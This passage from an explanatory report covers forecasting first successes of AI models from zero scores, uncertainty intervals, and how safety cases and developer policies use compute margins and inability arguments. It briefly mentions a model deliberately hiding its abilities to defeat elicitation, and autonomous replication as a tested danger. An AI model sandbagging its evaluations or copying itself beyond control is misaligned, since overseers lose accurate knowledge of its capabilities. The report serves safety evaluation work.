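In a separate experiment, they tested how 80% intervals narrow as more models' scores on a benchmark become known. On each of 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores, they kept the same ten scores hidden and revealed a growing number of the others.

| Scores revealed | Outcomes inside the 80% interval | Median width (points) |
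|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.9% | 32.3 |
| 10 | 79.8% | 25.3 |
| 15 | 80.0% | 23.3 |
| 20 | 79.8% | 23.0 |

The intervals' coverage is almost exactly right, and most of the narrowing comes from the first few extra scores. But even the narrowest interval is too wide to be useful near the floor. Around a forecast of 1%, it would run from −10.5% to 12.5%. And 20 scores of zero on a new benchmark would not have given a forecaster the information that 20 varied scores gave here.

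Asking a language model to write the interval gives worse coverage. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested this on general numerical questions rather than benchmark scores, and no model's 90% intervals contained 90% of the answers. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave intervals that contained 79.1% of the answers, and DeepSeek v3.2's contained 61.5%.

### Averaging over two curves

All these ranges can be far too narrow if the forecaster considers only one curve. Three scores of 0 out of 100 were compatible with both curve A, which gives the next model a success rate of 0.3%, and curve B, which gives it 60%. If the next model also attempts 100 problems, A's 95% interval is 0 to 2 problems solved, and B's is 50 to 69.

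A forecaster who initially thought the two curves equally likely would now give B a 30% chance, and averaging over both produces a 95% interval of 0 to 67. This interval reflects the uncertainty better than either narrow one, but it is still misleading because the chance of a score between 3 and 44 is only about 0.3%. Reporting a 70% chance of a score near zero and a 30% chance of one near 60 would be clearer.

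The upper limit also depends heavily on how plausible B seemed at the start.

| Chance of B before the zeros | Chance of B after them | 95% interval for the next score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 0 to 67 |
| 10% | 4% | 0 to 59 |
| 4% | 2% | 0 to 2 |

Two forecasters who disagree only about whether B had a 4% or a 10% chance would publish very different intervals. The forecaster who chose 10% would publish a wide interval that doesn't show how unlikely a high score is, while the one who chose 4% would publish a narrow interval that leaves out the possibility of a high score.

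The distribution for the onset also has two peaks. If onset is defined as the compute at which models succeed 3% of the time, it is 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP under B and 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP under A, about 1,600 times as much.

### Why intervals miss too often at the floor

Averaging helps only if the true curve is among those considered. In the earlier comparison of assumed forms, knowing two success rates exactly would have given each of the four fixed forms a curve band of zero width, yet their forecasts ranged from 2% to 50%. The standard methods measure only how precisely the data determine the constants of the chosen formula, so more attempts per model cannot remove the error from choosing the wrong formula.

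Snell and colleagues' CoLA results are a real example. Without the two smallest fine-tuning sets, the errors implied by the posterior ran from 0.58 to 0.71 nats, so the posterior gave less than a 5% chance to any onset within half a nat of the true one. The formula still fitted a narrow set of constants, but it was extrapolating from too far away.

Counting related models as independent also makes intervals too narrow. Suppose that 40 models come from eight families of five, and that errors within a family have a correlation of 0.8. For estimating the overall height of a curve, they are worth only

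40 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 9.5

independent models. An interval calculated as if there were 40 would be about half as wide as it should be, and its coverage would fall from 95% to about 66%. Cai and colleagues allow for family resemblance, but they count each fine-tuned version of a model as a separate family. Their 170 families include dozens built on Llama 3 8B or Gemma 2, so the number of independent development efforts is much smaller.

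The next model is also usually stronger than all the earlier ones and may have had a new kind of training, so it can't be treated as a random pick from the same group. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calibrated their intervals on randomly hidden scores. In a separate test, they predicted the newest third of models less accurately when they trained on the oldest third than when they trained on the middle third. Intervals calibrated on randomly hidden scores would therefore tend to be too narrow for a later generation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found low-scoring models harder to predict than high-scoring ones.

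Symmetric intervals can also mislead readers because scores cannot fall below zero. Readers may assume that an 80% interval leaves a 10% chance of a score above it and a 10% chance of a score below it. If the lower limit is zero or less, no score can fall below the interval, so the chance of a score above it is 20%. A forecaster concerned about a first success should state a one-sided upper limit and the probability of a score above it.

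### Testing coverage when every model has failed

A coverage test at the floor must meet the same two conditions as a backtest of first successes. Every model used in the fit must fail the task, and the tester must choose the tasks without looking at the new models' results.

A coverage figure for all such tasks together could still be misleadingly high, as in the example of the 100 flat runs. Counting only the tasks on which the next model succeeded would bias the figure downward, because that selects the surprises, and even well-calibrated intervals should miss some of those. A fairer check groups the forecasts before anyone sees the outcomes. For example, researchers could take every task for which the method put the 95% upper limit below a score of 5% and count how often the next model exceeded that limit.

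If the limit never failed, a test would need 59 independent tasks to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time, and 299 to show that it fails less than 1% of the time. Since one strong model can succeed at many tasks at once, the test should include several new models from different developers.

The test must also penalise width, because an interval from 0% to 100% never misses. A standard way to do this is the interval score, for which lower is better. For an interval meant to miss a share α of outcomes, it is

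width + (2/α) × the distance by which the outcome misses the interval

With α at 0.05, the interval of 0 to 2 scores 2 if the next model solves nothing and 2,322 if it solves 60 problems. The interval of 0 to 67 scores 67 in both cases. The wide interval has the lower, and therefore better, expected score whenever the chance that the model solves 60 problems is above about 3%.

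## Safety margins for the claim that the next model will still fail

A developer that has forecast when models will first succeed at a task can use the forecast to argue that its next model will still be unable to cause serious harm. This argument fits naturally in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that AI developers borrow the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

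### The premises of an inability argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the standard form of an inability argument. With some of its steps merged, it has four premises:

- **The test represents the threat.** A red team, a group of experts who think like attackers, has worked out how someone could cause a catastrophe with the model. It has then chosen safe "proxy tasks" that any model capable of this could also do.
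- **The tested model fails.** It cannot do the proxy tasks.
- **The elicitation was adequate.** The model still fails after fine-tuning on human demonstrations, and such fine-tuning reliably brings out what a model can do.
- **Nothing before the next test will cross the line.** The model will keep failing as it learns, as people modify it, and as they build better tools around it.

A developer can directly observe only that the tested model fails. The premise that failure will continue until the next test needs other support, and Clymer and colleagues suggest two ways to provide it. The developer can keep monitoring the model after release, which requires keeping its parameters secure, or forecast its abilities, for example by extrapolating from training compute. They were considering a released model that changes during use. For the next model, the premise must also account for more compute,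 new data and new training methods, and a developer can't monitor a model it hasn't trained yet.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how much work it takes to establish the other premises. The paper starts from a specific scenario, such as a model that helps someone without technical expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It turns the scenario into two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. In each exercise, the solver must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The pass marks are based on how well people at different skill levels do. The model fails if it can't raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

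Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. They warn that this argument could fail if evaluators under commercial pressure choose tasks that the model does badly on, or if a hostile state has better fine-tuning data than the testers.

A forecast also supports the elicitation premise in their template. A model that deliberately hid its abilities could defeat fine-tuning only after a sudden jump in capability, and they suggest that a smooth scaling trend is some evidence against such a jump. That evidence is weak when scores are at the floor.

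The template treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that probabilities might be more accurate. If each of the four premises independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 81%. Limiting the forecast's chance of error to 5% therefore addresses only part of the risk.

### Compute, time, capability and warning scores

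Clymer and colleagues call the distance between a model's abilities and dangerous ones a margin of safety. Developers can express it in several ways.

A margin in compute is the factor by which training compute could grow before models reach the dangerous level. Developers can apply it easily because they know how much compute they plan to use. But better training methods can bring models closer to that level without extra compute. Some developers therefore measure effective compute, the amount an older training method would have needed for the same performance.

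A margin in time is more useful for planning safeguards. A sample safety framework from METR (2025) includes a section for estimated timelines to higher risk tiers. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a margin in both time and compute. The margin covers a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, plus further training with more than 10% of the pretraining compute. Once improvements exceed either part of the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

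Clymer and colleagues propose measuring a margin in capability by testing models on parts of the dangerous task or on easier versions of it. The margin is the gap in difficulty between the hardest version a model can do and the dangerous task itself. Converting that gap into compute requires knowing how steeply success rises with compute, and this slope can't be estimated from scores of zero. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time, and the developer considers 10% dangerous. On a logistic curve, closing the gap takes 16 times as much compute if the slope is 2 logits per tenfold increase in compute, but 3 times as much if the slope is 5.

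A developer can also choose an easier test and set a warning score that models should reach before they become dangerous. Models already score above zero on the easier test, which avoids the floor, but the developer still has to know how far the warning score is from real danger. Anthropic (2023) planned to require stronger safeguards once a model reached a 50% success rate on a set of tasks related to autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reduced this threshold to a prompt for further testing in 2024 because it had decided that the abilities described did not require those safeguards, so the warning would have come too early. A late warning is more dangerous than an early one, and a developer can't check the timing until some model has become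 dangerous.

### How developers' rules have changed

By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had published safety frameworks, their policies for testing models and deciding when to add safeguards. Anthropic's first framework set an explicit safety margin in compute, and later versions explain why the company dropped it.

| Anthropic's policy | When to retest | Margin or forecast |
|---|---|---|
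| September 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold buffer, with internal forecasts before each training run |
| May 2025 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of other improvements | Informal forecasts up to the next round of tests |
| July 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models | No fixed multiple of compute |

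Anthropic intended its 2023 tests to give a warning while models were still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model just below the warning level could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. Anthropic also promised to forecast each new model's abilities, but only to inform people such as its executives and board.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not confidently predict one, and that it had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk to be minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The revised policy replaced the buffer with informal estimates because, according to the changelog, the science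 of evaluations was not mature enough for "confident predictions about the precise buffer". The company also began running its regular tests every six months instead of every three, because the shorter deadline had led to rushed work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that a model was far enough below each dangerous capability level. If it could not, it would act as though the model had reached that level. If a model was only just below a level, the official responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

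The 2026 policy requires Anthropic to separately analyse the risks of any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model, Anthropic must do this within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. One threshold still includes a forecast, since Anthropic will consider AI research dramatically accelerated if, among other conditions, it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation could plausibly explain.

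OpenAI's current rules include no such compute multiples. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach, the company tests any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that its existing safeguards don't cover. If its forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it also tests a checkpoint before training is finished. It begins work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what users could get from the model.

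In 2026, both companies reported trouble making inability arguments. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. That level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". After a few days of tests, it could no longer argue that Astra was incapable of such attacks, although the tests had not established that Astra could carry them out. OpenAI paused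 internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

### Calculating a margin in compute

Suppose a developer predicts that models will first succeed at a dangerous task with 6 times the current model's compute, and that the standard error is a factor of two. If errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, a model with m times the current compute has crossed the onset with probability

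P = Φ(ln(m/6) / ln 2)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A model with 3 times the current compute is one standard error below the predicted onset, so it has a 16% chance of having passed the true onset. To keep that chance at 5%, the developer must stay 1.645 standard errors below the prediction, which limits the next model to 6/2^1.645, or about 1.9 times the current compute.

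Suppose that better prompts, tools or post-training improve models as much as doubling their compute would, and that the forecast did not allow for this. The model with 3 times the compute then performs like one with 6 times.

| Compute relative to the current model | Chance of having crossed | Chance with a gain worth 2 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no further pretraining) | 0.5% | 6% |
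| 1.9 | 5% | 26% |
| 3 | 16% | 50% |
| 4 | 28% | 66% |
| 6 | 50% | 84% |

With the gain, even the current model's chance of having crossed the threshold exceeds the 5% limit. If the size of the gain is also uncertain by a factor of two, that chance rises to 13%. An argument that a finished model can't do a task can therefore stop being valid without a new training run.

A more precise forecast would help a lot. If the standard error were a factor of 1.5 and elicitation gave no gain, the model with 3 times the compute would have only a 4% chance of having crossed the threshold, and the 5% limit would allow 3.1 times the current compute.

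The right limit on the chance of a crossing depends on how often a crossing would lead to a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as a possible limit on the chance of a catastrophe while a system is deployed. If one crossing in fifty led to a catastrophe, the limit on the chance of a crossing would be 5%. If one in ten did, the limit would be 1%, and under the original forecast, the next model could use only 1.2 times the current compute.

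#### What the calculation implies for retesting

The same calculation shows how much Anthropic's original rule depended on knowing the buffer accurately. Testing at every fourfold increase was safe if the buffer was exactly sixfold, but if sixfold was an estimate with a standard error of a factor of two, a model just below the warning level had a 28% chance of passing the dangerous level by the next test. Anthropic suggested that higher risk levels might call for a test at every doubling, which would have cut this chance to 6%.

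The right time between tests depends on the pace of progress. For example, Anthropic's 2026 policy describes effective compute growing ninefold in a year, with compute and efficiency each growing threefold. At that pace, effective compute grows threefold in six months and 1.7-fold in three. If the predicted onset is at 6 times the current effective compute, the chance of crossing it between two tests is 16% when tests are six months apart and 4% when they are three months apart. Anthropic's extra analyses of more capable models would catch some of these crossings sooner.

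#### Compared with the published forecasts

A predicted onset at 6 times the current compute is further ahead than any successful forecast by Snell and colleagues, which ranged from 1.9 to 4.3 times ahead. If the predicted onset were at 4.3 times the current compute, with the same standard error, the 5% limit would be only 1.4 times. To justify training a model with 3 times the current compute, a developer would need a predicted onset at 9.4 times, or 19 times if elicitation could improve performance as much as doubling the compute.

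The assumed standard error may also be too small, since Snell and colleagues' 90% ranges missed the true onset in two of six cases. All six cases were ordinary benchmarks, so a developer could not simply assume that a forecast of when models will first succeed at a cyberattack would be as accurate.

### Whether a forecast should count in a safety case

The main argument for forecasting is that developers can test a model only once it exists. By then someone could steal its parameters, and the developer may need months to build safeguards. OpenAI had to pause some of its own work on Astra because its security controls were not yet strict enough. An accurate forecast could have given OpenAI time to tighten them first.

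Forecasts matter even more for models with openly released parameters. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively take such a model offline, so its safety case needs more foresight. The margin therefore has to cover every later improvement in fine-tuning and tools.

The main objection is that a figure such as 16% looks like a measurement even if it mostly reflects an assumed slope. Similarly, Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical limits on risk because numbers would suggest more rigour than anyone can yet achieve. Buhl and colleagues cite critics in other industries who say that safety cases can give false assurance. Trends can also fail without warning, as AISI's trend in cyber abilities did. People persuaded by this objection would rely on frequent testing and add safeguards as soon as a developer could no longer rule out danger.

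Frequent testing limits how far a model can get past the line before anyone notices, but it can't stop a model from crossing it. Tests also take time: Anthropic's 2025 policy aimed to finish a full round within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it would increase by another 20% in that month.

Much of the disagreement disappears if developers use forecasts only to bring tests and safeguards forward. A false alarm then causes some unnecessary work. In the example, a developer who added safeguards to the model with 3 times the compute would not have needed them 84% of the time. The safeguards would still be worth adding if they prevented a harm more than about six times their cost. OpenAI's rule about testing checkpoints during development uses forecasts this way.

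Using a forecast to postpone a test or leave out a safeguard requires much better evidence, because an error may go unnoticed until the model has caused harm. The developer would need to know how often the method predicts continued failure just before a success, and the published backtests have not measured this. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic required forecasts but acknowledged that they had to improve before it could rely on them to judge risk.

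Clymer and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working as models improve, however good the forecasts are. They argue that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities that developers test for. Developers would then have to argue that their safeguards can contain a capable model, or that the model will behave well even though it could do serious harm.
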